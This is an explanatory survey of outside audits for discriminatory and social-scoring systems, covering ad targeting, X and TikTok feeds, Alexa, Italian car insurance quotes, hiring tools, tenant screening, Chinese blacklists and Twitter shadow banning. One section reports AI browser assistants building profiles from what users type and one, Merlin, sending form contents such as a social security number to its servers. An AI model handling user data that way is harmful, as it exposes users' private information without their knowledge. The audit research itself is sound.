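In the best-known experiment, 1,000 agents opened Google's Ad Settings page, where users could see and edit what Google had recorded about them. Half set their gender to female and half to male. All then visited 100 popular employment websites and collected ads from the *Times of India* site. The classifier correctly identified the gender setting of 93% of the agents not used to train it. The strongest sign of a male agent was a pair of ads from a career coaching service, promising jobs that paid over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times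 to the female group.

The result was fragile because it came from one advertiser's campaign and mostly disappeared when that campaign wound down. The researchers ran the experiment in May 2014 and repeated it in July, when the ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male agents, but that was too few for a significant result. The classifier also did no better than chance (48% accuracy) in a May experiment whose agents did not visit the employment sites, so a declared gender may have mattered only alongside a history of job-hunting.

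Women who miss an ad for well-paid work arguably fare worse than men who see it. But the gender setting existed to target ads, so the data didn't really come from an unrelated context. Datta and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible, and they didn't claim anyone had broken the law.

Another of their experiments is closer to the pattern that the ban describes. In May, 500 agents visited 100 websites about substance abuse while 500 others idled, and then all of them collected ads on the same news site. The agents with the substance-abuse history saw ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed 3,309 times, 16% of all the ads they saw, while the controls saw none. Three variations in July, one of them on the *Guardian* site, gave similar results. Throughout the May experiment, the Ad Settings page listed no interests for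 any of the agents, so a user who checked it would have concluded that Google had inferred nothing.

Browsing about addiction had therefore affected the ads the agents saw on a newspaper's website. It is less clear what the advertising system had stored about them. The centre's website was among the 100, and the researchers suspected remarketing, in which a business advertises to people who have already visited its site. In that case the system might have stored only "visited this page", with no judgement about the person. But the agents could have seen the same ads if Google had labelled them likely addicts.

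### What an account says and how it behaves

AdFisher's agents visited fixed lists of websites. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes an audit of the social network X in which a language model, GPT-4o, decided what each account did. The audit ran 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election, and recorded over 200,000 occasions on which X showed an account a post.

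The accounts belonged to 14 personas. For each persona, the researchers drew an age, gender, home city, ethnicity and level of education from population data, added one of nine political types from a Pew Research Center survey, and put these traits into a fixed prompt. Every account ran eight sessions a day, each about ten minutes long. Half the sessions used X's "For You" feed, where an algorithm selects the posts, and half used the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

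The researchers randomly divided each persona's 80 accounts into four groups of 20. In one group, they gave X the persona's own details. In each of the other three, they changed one detail: the date of birth on the account, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the internet address. The prompt stayed the same, so an account might behave like a 25-year-old progressive while its date of birth on X made it 55.

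This separates identity from behaviour, which scripted sock puppets usually mix. All 80 accounts would react to a given post in the same way, so a systematic difference between the groups has to come from the detail that X could see. Their likes might diverge once X started showing them different posts, but the changed detail would have caused that too.

The researchers measured how much more of each type of post an account saw in the "For You" feed than in the "Following" feed, at first without regard to the changed details. The table shows the change in each type's share of the feed. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

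| Type of post | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with many followers | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

The political types existed only in the prompts, so X presumably inferred an account's leaning from whom it followed and what it liked. This makes the gap in toxic posts look like a response to the accounts' behaviour. The gap is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the experiment did not assign politics at random and the personas also differed in age, gender and location. The percentages are also relative to each account's own "Following" feed, so an account that followed polite people would show a bigger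 increase from the same number of toxic posts.

The randomised part tested how showing age, gender and location affected the extra share of each of six types of post. Averaged over all personas, two of the 18 effects were significant at the 5% level. Showing an older age raised the extra share of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and showing a more urban location lowered the extra share of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither was significant after correction for testing 18 effects.

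Opposite effects on different personas can cancel out in an average. If an older birth date adds two points of toxic posts for one persona and removes two for another, X has used age both times, but the average effect is zero. The researchers therefore estimated the effects for each persona separately. Of the 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 13. A joint test for each type of post also rejected the hypothesis that the details made no difference to any persona, and all six results remained significant after correction. For left-leaning posts, seven effects on individual personas were significant, although none of the average effects was.

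X probably responded to these details in ways that depended on the rest of the account. It is much less certain which personas gained or lost, because each estimate rested on groups of only 20 accounts, and the researchers called this part exploratory. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on profile details when it has little other data.

An audit for social scoring can miss effects that cancel out across groups. If a landlord's system penalised late-night comings and goings among young tenants but rewarded them among nurses, an average over all tenants might show no effect. An auditor can address this by choosing a few kinds of tenant in advance and creating enough accounts of each kind to measure the effect separately, though this multiplies the number of accounts needed.

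She would probably also reverse the X design, which keeps behaviour fixed and changes identity. Social scoring often starts from behaviour, so she would keep the name, age and address fixed and change one habit. A simple script that changes only that habit would give a cleaner comparison than a language model, which might change others too.

### Following data from one context into another

In AdFisher's experiments, the history and the ads were both on the web. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues tested whether what people say to a smart speaker at home affects how much advertisers offer to pay to reach them online (*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, 2022). They set up nine Amazon Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an interest category such as dating, religion or pets. On each speaker, they installed the 50 most reviewed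 voice apps in its category and played sample commands in a computer-generated voice. A tenth speaker, the control, had its own account but no apps or commands.

A browser logged in to each Amazon account then visited websites that auction their advertising space in a way that lets the browser see the bids. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about, so a higher bid suggests that information about the person has reached them. When the researchers had only installed the apps, the bids did not discernibly differ from the control's. After they had also played the commands, the median bid was higher than the control's for all nine interests, and about five times as high for the pets account. The differences were significant for six of the nine after correction for multiple tests.

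Each interest had only one account and one speaker, so something peculiar to that account could explain a difference in bids. The researchers collected bids 25 times after the commands, but repeating the measurement on one account can't rule this out, as using 25 separately randomised accounts could. The lack of a difference before the commands makes such a quirk less likely. So does the data Amazon returned when Iqbal and colleagues requested it. The file for the fashion account listed "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" among its advertising interests, so Amazon had attached labels to the account after receiving its commands. Amazon returned no such file for several other accounts.

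This is good evidence that information moved from people's homes to advertisers, and that Amazon turned it into a stored label in between. After the researchers released a draft of their findings, Amazon updated its privacy pages to state that it uses such interactions to target ads. However, a higher bid doesn't obviously harm the person it concerns, since the advertiser pays it and the person sees an ad.

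In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues looked for similar transfers in ten AI browser assistants, extensions that answer questions and summarise web pages. They invented a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who loved equestrian sports. In one set of runs they revealed these five facts in searches, for instance by mentioning a home in Beverly Hills, and then asked the assistant yes-or-no questions about him. They repeated the questions in a new browser tab and asked for three holiday activities. They counted a suggestion involving horses as personalised. They had picked an unusual hobby because an assistant might suggest something like hiking to anybody.

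Four assistants, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider, picked up all five facts and carried them into the new tab. Control runs, in which the researchers had revealed nothing, showed that two of these results are doubtful. Monica and Sider still answered yes about the man's age and hobby and still produced personalised suggestions. Vekaria and colleagues thought these assistants might be treating the questions themselves as clues. An assistant that tends to say yes would also give some of those answers.

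The other two, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot, showed no sign of a profile when the researchers only browsed websites that hinted at the same facts. Both tools had retained what a user typed, which requires much less inference than working out someone's income from their browsing.

The researchers also intercepted the traffic leaving the browser. They found that an assistant called Merlin sent its own servers the contents of web forms, including a social security number entered on a US tax authority page. Intercepting traffic lets an auditor see directly which context the data came from, which she could only infer by comparing outputs, but it doesn't show her what the company does with the data.

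### How fast a system reacts

An auditor does not need to keep fake accounts running for very long on TikTok. In *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), bots with assigned interests watched the "For You" feed, which typically shifted strongly towards those interests within the first 200 videos. The speed and strength of the shift varied by interest. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a longer test. Each account was given an initial history, and after a day its recommendations were recorded for 15 days.

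These figures probably don't apply to the systems that worry people most. A video feed gets a new reaction from its user every few seconds, but a landlord gets only one rent payment a month, so collecting 200 of them would take nearly 17 years.

### Testing a legal ban with fake accounts

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) also audited TikTok, and it tested a legal ban directly. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show minors ads based on profiling. The study created pairs of TikTok accounts, one registered to a 16- or 17-year-old and the other to a 20- or 21-year-old. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming), and both connected through Germany. After a day spent building up the interest, each account used TikTok for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025.

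The six accounts saw 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as some form of advertising. To measure profiling, the researchers took the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracted the share of ads on that topic seen by accounts of the same age with other interests. They subtracted this baseline because some topics are common in TikTok ads generally. An account interested in beauty, for example, would see plenty of beauty ads even without profiling.

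The audit found no evidence of profiling in the paid ads shown to the minors' accounts. Promotional videos by influencers and brands did follow the minors' interests, and the effect was five to eight times as strong as in the paid ads shown to adults. The Act's definition of an advertisement covers only what the platform is paid to promote, so TikTok appeared to comply despite showing minors these videos. The numbers are rough because the audit used one account for each combination of age and interest, but they do provide evidence about profiling in ads shown to minors, which the Act regulates.

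It could do so because that law bans a kind of profiling outright. Solarova and colleagues only had to show that ads followed interests, not that anyone was worse off. The ban on social scoring also requires worse treatment, and sock-puppet audits provide the least evidence of this. The audits described here found altered ads, feeds, bids and chatbot answers. The Commission regards ordinary targeted advertising as lawful, and a feed with more toxic posts is unpleasant but much less serious than losing a benefit or being refused a flat.

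### Banks, insurers and welfare offices

The decisions that would most clearly count as social scoring are also the hardest to test with a fake account. A bank, an insurer or a welfare office usually checks an applicant's identity before making an important decision. An invented person fails that check, and an auditor who forged documents to pass it would risk committing fraud. Even if the fake applicant passed, the late rent or unpaid fine would have to appear in the records that the institution consults, such as a credit agency's file or a government register, and an auditor can't add it to them through the account's online activity.

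Fake accounts are better suited to testing businesses that build their own record of a customer and ask for little proof of identity. Online shops, travel sites and dating apps are plausible candidates, and some of them can harm customers by raising prices, refusing refunds or suspending accounts. Even there, a convincing history might require real purchases.

Volunteers would pass the identity check lawfully, since they would use their real identities. Researchers have already recruited volunteers to study social media feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* lists the drawbacks: recruiting people is expensive, the auditor can study only the kinds of people who sign up, and she can neither see nor control their past.

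None of the audits described here used volunteers to test how a bank, an insurer or a welfare office treats people. Vekaria and colleagues came closest. They logged in to their own accounts on private sites, including a health portal, a bank and the US tax authority, but they were testing what the browser assistants took from those pages, not how those institutions treated them. Their university's ethics board exempted the work because it used the researchers' personal accounts and had no outside participants.

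A volunteer study of social scoring could still assign behaviour at random, provided the behaviour was harmless. An auditor could ask a randomly chosen half of the volunteers to switch internet provider or shop late at night, though it would be wrong to ask them to stop paying their rent. Some months later, everyone would request the same insurance quote. The volunteers' different pasts would add noise without favouring either group, so she would need many of them. As with fake applicants, detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 30% would take about 580 people, all willing to take part for months and then apply for insurance.

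## Paired tests that change one trait

Many insurers quote a price to anyone who fills in an online form, before checking their identity. An auditor can therefore submit the form twice, changing only one answer, and compare the prices. This is much quicker than running accounts or following volunteers for months.

The method comes from tests for discrimination in housing and employment. In fair housing enforcement, two testers who differ only in a trait such as race approach the same landlord, and consistent differences in treatment count as evidence of discrimination (*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, 2026). Economists adapted the idea to job applications. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job adverts with invented résumés (described in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026). Résumés with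 distinctively White-sounding names got substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with Black-sounding names. Economists still use this method, and for *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), researchers sent randomly generated résumés to 9,220 job openings.

One person can act as both testers when the test uses a quote form or a telephone. AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* reports that Udo Enwereuzor, an adviser at the Italian charity COSPE who has Italian and Nigerian nationality, called the same car insurer twice in 2002. He gave a different nationality each time and was quoted two different prices. COSPE later ran the test on insurers' quote forms. Two Italian researchers entered their own details, then repeated the request with only the nationality or birthplace changed.

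A single pair proves little, because the insurer may have updated its rates between the two requests or may be testing different prices on different visitors. An auditor needs many pairs and a measure of how much two quotes differ when nothing about the driver has changed.

### The Italian car insurance audits

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, met both needs in an audit of a popular Italian comparison website. In the second half of January 2024 they requested quotes for invented drivers, varying ten facts:

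- gender
- birthplace (Milan, Rome, Naples, Morocco or China)
- age (25 or 32)
- home city (Milan or Naples)
- marital status (married, single or widowed)
- education (a master's degree or no qualification)
- job (employee or jobseeker)
- car (an old diesel with a large engine or a new petrol car with a small one)
- distance driven in a year (10,000 or 30,000 km)
- claims class, a grade that summarises the driver's accident record (four levels)

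The researchers made 7,680 queries, one for each possible combination of traits. For each trait, every driver therefore has a counterpart who differs only in that trait. For example, each of the 1,536 drivers born in Morocco matches a driver born in Milan in the other nine traits.

To guard against price changes during the fortnight, the researchers sorted the profiles into blocks, then shuffled the blocks and the profiles within each one. They also sent control pairs of identical queries to measure how much of a gap comes from the website and the insurers rather than the driver.

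The table compares the cheapest quote each driver received. A positive gap means the first driver in the pair was quoted the higher price.

| Pair | Gap of €5 or less | Median gap | Middle 90% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical queries (control pairs) | 98% | €0 | €0 to €0 |
| Woman / man | 89% | €0 | −€14 to €6 |
| Born in Rome / Milan | 25% | €8 | €0 to €10 |
| Born in Naples / Milan | 10% | €29 | −€8 to €538 |
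| Born in Morocco / Milan | 0% | €125 | −€255 to €539 |
| Born in China / Milan | 10% | €103 | −€104 to €395 |
| Aged 25 / 32 | 1% | €64 | −€1 to €549 |
| Living in Naples / Milan | 31% | €147 | −€255 to €1,752 |
| Single / married | 79% | €0 | −€33 to €83 |
| Widowed / married | 79% | €0 | −€30 to €183 |
| No qualification / master's degree | 77% | €0 | −€9 to €491 |
| Jobseeker / employee | 70% | €0 | −€377 to €283 |

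The first column matters most because random variation can't explain the difference it shows. Pairs of identical drivers got practically the same cheapest quote 98% of the time, while pairs of otherwise identical drivers born in Morocco and Milan did so 0% of the time. The median shows that in half of these Morocco–Milan pairs, the driver born in Morocco faced a price at least €125 higher. But the last column shows that in at least one pair in twenty, the driver born in Morocco got an offer at least €255 cheaper.

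Averages are less helpful here. The control pairs, which tested the same driver twice, had an average gap of €7 although nearly all of them matched, so a few must have differed by hundreds of euros. The average gap between women and men was €4, which is smaller than the average gap in the control pairs.

Gender is the trait that insurers most clearly may not use, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2011. The median gap between women's and men's quotes was zero. Rondina and colleagues also applied a sign test, which counts how often each twin got the lower quote but ignores the size of the difference. Women and men got the lower quote about equally often (p = 0.72). But 11% of these pairs differed by more than €5, against 2% of the control pairs. When the researchers averaged each driver's five cheapest quotes, the share for the gender pairs rose to 22%. Gender probably affected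 some drivers' quotes, but in both directions, so the effects cancelled out in the median, as in the audit of X.

Education, job and marital status are more relevant to social scoring because they are less obviously connected with driving. They made no difference to the cheapest quote for most drivers, but at least 5% of drivers without a qualification faced a price €491 or more above that of their twin with a master's degree. The effects were broader across the five cheapest quotes, where the median gap was €99 for having no qualification, €35 for being widowed, €22 for looking for work and €10 for being single. All these differences were significant at the 5% level, but the researchers made 11 comparisons and didn't report exact p-values for most of them, so the weakest might not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

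Rondina and colleagues suggest that such traits may stand in for age, because younger drivers have more accidents. That explanation does not fit their design well, since both twins had given the same age. An insurer might instead have found that widowed or less educated drivers make more claims at any age. If so, it could argue that the data are relevant, and a paired test would not help a court decide whether the insurer was right.

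The researchers also checked which insurers made an offer at all. Two of the six made one to every driver, and the other four were selective in different ways. One quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco. Another quoted for almost all drivers in the worst claims class and for nobody else, perhaps because it could charge them more.

### What had changed since 2020

The audit repeated *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021), which collected quotes for 2,160 drivers in July 2020. The median surcharge for being born in Naples rather than Milan was €27 in 2020 and €29 in 2024. For being born in Rome rather than Milan, it was €10 in 2020 and €8 in 2024. The two sets of drivers were not identical, but there is no sign that the practice was fading.

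The audits used different foreign countries of birth, which weakens that comparison. In 2020 the median surcharge was €57 for drivers born in Ghana, €56 for Laos and €17 for Romania. The higher figures for Morocco and China in 2024 could reflect the choice of countries as much as any change in prices.

In 2020, access to quotes followed a clearer pattern. Drivers aged 18 saw 7.1 quotes on average and drivers aged 32 saw 9.8, while two identical queries differed by only 0.17. One insurer quoted for every driver in Rome and Milan but for only 26% of those in Naples. Missing quotes can also look like price discrimination. In 84% of the pairs with the largest price gaps against women, the company that made the man's cheapest offer was missing from the woman's results. The 2024 audit found no general trend of this kind, but it left out 18-year-olds, the group with the fewest offers.

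To find out whether the comparison website was causing the price gap, Fabris and colleagues also made 288 queries directly on one insurer's own site in December 2020, a check that other testers could copy. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos faced a median surcharge of €213 there, so the insurer's own pricing was enough to produce the gap.

They also ruled out the excuse, which an insurer had once given UNAR, Italy's anti-discrimination office, that birthplace showed where someone had learned to drive. The insurer's form had a question for foreign-born drivers about when they had arrived in Italy, and the researchers entered 2004, two years before their invented driver got a licence. They chose Laos because only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, too few for any insurer to have estimated their risk from its own customers.

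### How the insurers and the supervisor responded

Italian authorities had objected to these surcharges before either audit. In 2012, UNAR recommended equal prices for Italians and foreigners. According to the Italian anti-racism site Cronache di ordinario razzismo, the insurance supervisor, IVASS, wrote to insurers in November 2014 that surcharges by country of birth were highly discriminatory and asked them to leave birthplace out of their quotes. Neither document was binding. IVASS does not appear to have responded publicly to the 2021 audit or its repetition.

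The 2021 audit named no companies, so the journalist Boscarol (2022), in *Se la discriminazione è assicurata*, ran invented drivers through online quote forms and identified four of the insurers as Genertel, Mps, Quixa and Con.Te. Some of the insurers then responded. Genertel denied using birthplace and objected that an invented profile matches nothing in the databases, which can change the price. The researchers replied that, by this argument, an insurer would be giving invalid quotes to anyone it had no record of. There is also precedent for the method, since IVASS itself tests the market with hypothetical profiles. Genertel's answer is still useful to an auditor, because it suggests that the price depends partly on records the applicant never sees.

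Rather than deny this, Mps said it had found that people who live away from their place of birth drive less and on quieter roads. This can't explain the general pattern in the audits, because foreign-born drivers all live away from their birthplace, yet they usually faced higher prices.

Quixa's case shows that a company can satisfy one test and fail the next. About ten years earlier, lawyers had taken it to court in Milan with their own paired quotes. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, it quoted €414 for an Italian driver and €625 for one from Cameroon. Fabris and colleagues recount that Quixa and another insurer then promised to stop using citizenship, and the case ended. By 2022, Boscarol was finding that Quixa's prices varied with birthplace. An auditor who retested only citizenship might have concluded that the problem was solved.

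### Tools that display a personality score

The insurance audits found worse treatment, but no score. Some hiring tools, by contrast, produce a score that the customer can read. Two investigations from the early 2020s tested such tools by changing details that should not have mattered.

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examines Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate a job applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. The researchers ran different versions of real applicants' documents through each tool and compared the scores. They took their standard from psychology, where scores from a test used to make decisions about individuals should correlate at 0.90 at least, and preferably 0.95, when the same people are tested twice.

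Both tools often produced a substantially different personality from someone's résumé than from the same person's LinkedIn profile, although the vendors treated the two as interchangeable. Crystal frequently scored the same résumé differently as a PDF than as plain text. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool was a valid test, since a score that changes with the file format can't reliably measure personality.

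An auditor can treat these comparisons as control pairs, and their result is alarming. If the format alone shifts the score, a test of another trait has to keep the format constant and still show an effect larger than that noise. The researchers also varied whether a résumé included the address of the applicant's LinkedIn page. This design is promising for testing social scoring, because a tool that responds to the link itself may be fetching data from outside the document.

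The other investigation tested Retorio, a German tool that derives a personality profile from a video interview. BR (2023), the Bavarian public broadcaster, lists its 2021 report on the tool among its investigations of AI systems that can harm society. When the reporters changed a candidate's appearance, for instance with glasses or a headscarf, or changed the background of the video, the personality scores also changed.

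These results come from tests of software from about five years ago, and the current versions may behave differently. Retorio now presents itself mainly as a staff training platform, though it still describes using its videos to screen applicants. It also advertises that its profile shows how well a person fits a job "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". The AI Act has since classed systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk.

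An auditor of such a tool has to show that somebody acts on its evaluation, but doesn't have to infer that the evaluation takes place or that it concerns personal characteristics. Crystal claimed that 90% of the largest American companies used its products, but neither Crystal nor Humantic AI separated hiring from other uses such as sales. A candidate with a poor score might have lost a job because of it, or the employer might never have looked at the score.

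### A tenant score with a cut-off

Recent hiring audits rarely test the software that employers use. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models directly, rather than an employer's system, on 24,024 constructed pairs of Black and White applicants for real job postings. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, demonstrated their method on 100 invented candidates.

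A tenant-screening case from the United States comes closer. Tenant Turner sells software that lets landlords advertise homes and decide who may book a viewing. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Housing Discrimination Complaint* (2024) says the software scored applicants from 1 to 10 on their answers to questions the landlord had picked. Applicants who scored 6 or more could book, and the rest were told they did not qualify. One question asked about housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that cover part of the rent for people on low incomes.

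On 21 December 2021, two testers asked to see the same home in Charlotte, North Carolina. The tester with a voucher got an on-screen notice that the property was not available to voucher holders. The other, who had listed a job as the source of income, got an email to arrange a viewing. The match was imperfect because one tester was a woman and the other a man, but the stated reason for the refusal was the voucher.

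Most of the Alliance's other tests were not paired. From late 2021, the Alliance and two local groups ran more than 50 test parts, mainly by sending testers with vouchers to listings that already excluded them. In 45 of these the tester could not book, and in 44 the "Sorry" screen appeared. A second tester adds little when a system displays the reason for its refusals this openly.

The tests led to a change in the product. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (1 July 2026), the company removed the functions that could filter out voucher holders and paid $85,000 to the three groups. It admitted no wrongdoing and said that tenants could always have contacted landlords directly.

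An outsider could document a score, a cut-off and a refusal in this deployed system, but the EU's ban on social scoring would probably not have covered it. The landlord chose the criteria and the software applied them, which seems closer to a fixed list of points than to inference. The applicant also supplied the facts herself, in one sitting. The tests did not show whether the voucher lowered the score or triggered a separate filter.

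### From a different price to social scoring

A paired test can show more clearly than any other outside method that a trait changes how a system treats people. But the auditor can vary only what the form asks for, and no insurer's form asks about library books or late rent. If the insurer gets such facts elsewhere, the test will not show their effect.

She also has to guess which available fields matter, and in which combinations. Adding one more yes-or-no trait to the 2024 audit would have doubled it to 15,360 queries, or about 22 days at the researchers' rate of 700 a day. They had already dropped some values used in the earlier study because the website kept blocking their automated requests. Testing a random sample of combinations, as in the hotel audit, would need fewer queries but be more likely to miss an effect confined to a few kinds of driver.

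A single quote can't show that the insurer tracks anyone over time. The closest thing to a history in these audits is the claims class, a score built from years of conduct. It improves by one step after a year without an at-fault accident and otherwise worsens by two, and a worse class raises the price. Because that conduct is driving, the class would count as related data.

A gap in prices also doesn't show whether AI produced it. In a survey by IVASS (2023), 27% of insurers used machine learning in processes that directly affect customers, mainly to prevent fraud, handle claims and predict which customers were about to leave. Pricing was not among the main uses. The surcharge for Laos looks unjustified because there were so few Laotians to learn from, but for the same reason a model could hardly have inferred their risk. Fabris and colleagues thought somebody's subjective choice was the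 more plausible source.

Boscarol found that many Italian car insurance quote sites look up the car's number plate in the public vehicle register and fill in the owner's details themselves. This lookup may be the auditor's best lead, but it also makes it hard to pose as someone else. A volunteer who entered her own plate would get a price based on whatever the insurer could find out about her. She could still change one answer on the form and compare the two prices, but she couldn't change the data held about her, and she would have to request that data to learn what it was.

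## Scraped pages and the right to collect them

Unlike invented drivers, real people have pasts that an insurer can look up, and public web pages show some of what happens to them. An auditor can gather hundreds of thousands of these outcomes by scraping, which means automatically collecting what a website shows. Her program opens each page, extracts the fields she wants, such as a name, a penalty and the reason for it, and saves them in a table.

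In exchange, she loses control over which history each person has. Suppose she scrapes a site where landlords rate tenants and finds the label "unreliable" three times as often among tenants who shop late at night. Many of these late-night shoppers may work night shifts, earn less and fall behind with the rent, and any of these confounders could explain the label. She can compare tenants who match on everything the site displays, but they may still differ in other ways.

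### Chinese blacklists and redlists

Confounders matter least when a page gives the reason for a penalty. Chinese authorities publish many such pages as part of the country's social credit system. Blacklists name people and companies that have broken a rule, and redlists name those the authorities want to praise.

In *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed 194,829 behaviour records from Beijing's social credit website and 942 reports on citizens' conduct from the national site, Credit China. The sites were explicit about bad behaviour and its penalties but vague about good behaviour and its rewards, so a reader could work out how people got onto a blacklist but not exactly how they earned praise.

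Engelmann and colleagues followed this up in *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System* (2021), which covered 30 provincial-level regions and identified 273 blacklists and 154 redlists. Authorities used most of the lists to enforce laws and regulate industries, though some redlists rewarded political or moral conduct. The regions differed in what they published and how easily the public could find it. During the COVID-19 outbreak, authorities quickly added lists to support the new health rules, so an auditor's data from a single earlier scrape would soon have been out of date.

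These findings contradict the common belief that China gives each citizen a single national score. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) described a patchwork of local pilots and called "social credit system" a blanket term for initiatives that mainly strengthen the enforcement of existing laws. *State surveillance in the digital age* (2024) also rejected the idea of a single system, because the schemes do not share one goal.

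A patchwork can still punish people severely. The best-known national blacklist names people who have not obeyed a court judgment, often because they haven't paid a debt, and bars them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. The EU bans AI social scoring that leads to people being treated badly in an unrelated context, and losing access to trains over a debt resembles that. But an ordinary database can store the names and block the tickets, so a European copy of the blacklist might fall outside the ban, which covers only AI systems.

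Scraping worked well here because the authorities wanted people to read the lists, since public shame is part of the punishment. A landlord or an insurer with a hidden score has no such motive to publish it. Even the Chinese pages show only the reasons that officials chose to publish, and an auditor can't tell from them whether anything else influenced who was listed.

### Random bugs or a pattern on Twitter

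Twitter (now X) gave no reasons when it made accounts harder to find, a practice users called "shadow banning". In July 2018 the company denied the practice and attributed the problems it acknowledged to bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested whether random bugs could explain the restrictions.

They looked for three kinds of restriction:

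- a suggestion ban, where Twitter never suggests the account to someone typing a name
- a search ban, where the account is missing from search results even for its exact name
- a ghost ban, where a notice that the tweet is unavailable replaces the account's posts in a conversation

An account with any of these restrictions was harder to find, whatever the cause. Twitter may have restricted other accounts in ways the researchers couldn't detect, so the counts are minimums.

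In April 2020, the researchers checked more than 2.5 million profiles using 86 machines. They started from four groups: random accounts, celebrities, suspected troll bots and members of the French parliament. From each account, they moved to the people it had recently replied to or retweeted, and then to those people's contacts. This produced thousands of small maps of who interacted with whom, each with at most 1,123 accounts.

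About 2.34% of the accounts on the maps around random users were restricted, compared with 1.97% around bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around French politicians. Evenly spread bugs would not produce these differences, but the groups also differed in many other ways. Le Merrer and colleagues therefore based their main test on the random group, which contained over 400,000 accounts.

The first hypothesis represented Twitter's explanation. If bugs restrict accounts at random, every account has the same 2.34% chance of being restricted, regardless of what happens to its contacts. A map of 703 accounts should then contain about 16 restricted ones, but one map of that size contained about 319, or 45%. Under this hypothesis, the probability of that is about 10⁻³¹⁵. Other large maps had far fewer restricted accounts than expected.

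The rival hypothesis was based on a simple model from epidemiology, in which each account starts with a 1.5% chance of being restricted, and each restricted account then passes the restriction to each of its contacts with a probability of 9.55%. The researchers chose these numbers to match the overall share of restricted accounts and how often such accounts had restricted contacts. In the data, 9.3% of a restricted account's contacts were also restricted, about four times the overall rate.

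The researchers then simulated the epidemic 10,000 times on each map and compared the results with the real counts. The real counts were very unlikely under the random-bug hypothesis over five times as often as under the epidemic one. The epidemic model had an advantage because it had an extra adjustable number and they had fitted it to the same data, but that advantage is much too small to explain a map with 319 restricted accounts where chance predicts 16.

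The result rules out bugs that affect accounts independently. But a bug that affected posts in one language, or users of one app, would also produce clusters, because those people talk to each other. The result also doesn't show that Twitter penalized people for interacting with certain accounts. People who post similar things tend to interact, so a penalty for certain posts would produce similar clusters.

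For social scoring, it matters a lot whether a platform penalises people for their own conduct or for their friends'. An auditor could follow accounts over time, as Le Merrer and colleagues suggest, to see whether restrictions appear after people start interacting. She could also run fake accounts that post the same harmless things and randomly assign half the accounts to reply to restricted users.

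There were some signs that Twitter started with mild penalties and moved on to harsher ones. Every account with a ghost ban also had a search ban, and 97% had a suggestion ban, whereas only 9% of accounts with a suggestion ban had a ghost ban. But the researchers saw each account only once, so they couldn't check whether any account's penalties had become harsher over time.

They also trained a program to use 18 facts from an account's public profile to predict whether the account was restricted. It was right 81% of the time on a sample where guessing would have been right half the time. The most useful facts included how much media an account had posted and how many others it followed, though no single fact was decisive. The restrictions were therefore related to how people used Twitter, but the program could have been picking up side effects of whatever Twitter was reacting to.

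The study shows worse treatment of a large number of real people, which the fake-account audits could not. But both the conduct and the penalty were on Twitter, so the "unrelated context" part of the ban would probably not apply. The auditor would have to show that the restrictions were unjustified or disproportionate, which would require knowing what each user had done. A Dutch user restricted on X later took that question to court.

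### Car insurance prices by postcode

An auditor can adjust for a confounder if someone has measured it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) does this with Illinois car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The data contain 31,382 prices from 34 insurers in 923 zip codes. All the prices are for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry.

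Since only the address changes, the driver's own traits can't explain the differences in price, but differences between places might. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, the average quote was $482 a year, compared with $356 elsewhere. Insurers also paid about 12% more in claims per insured car in those zip codes.

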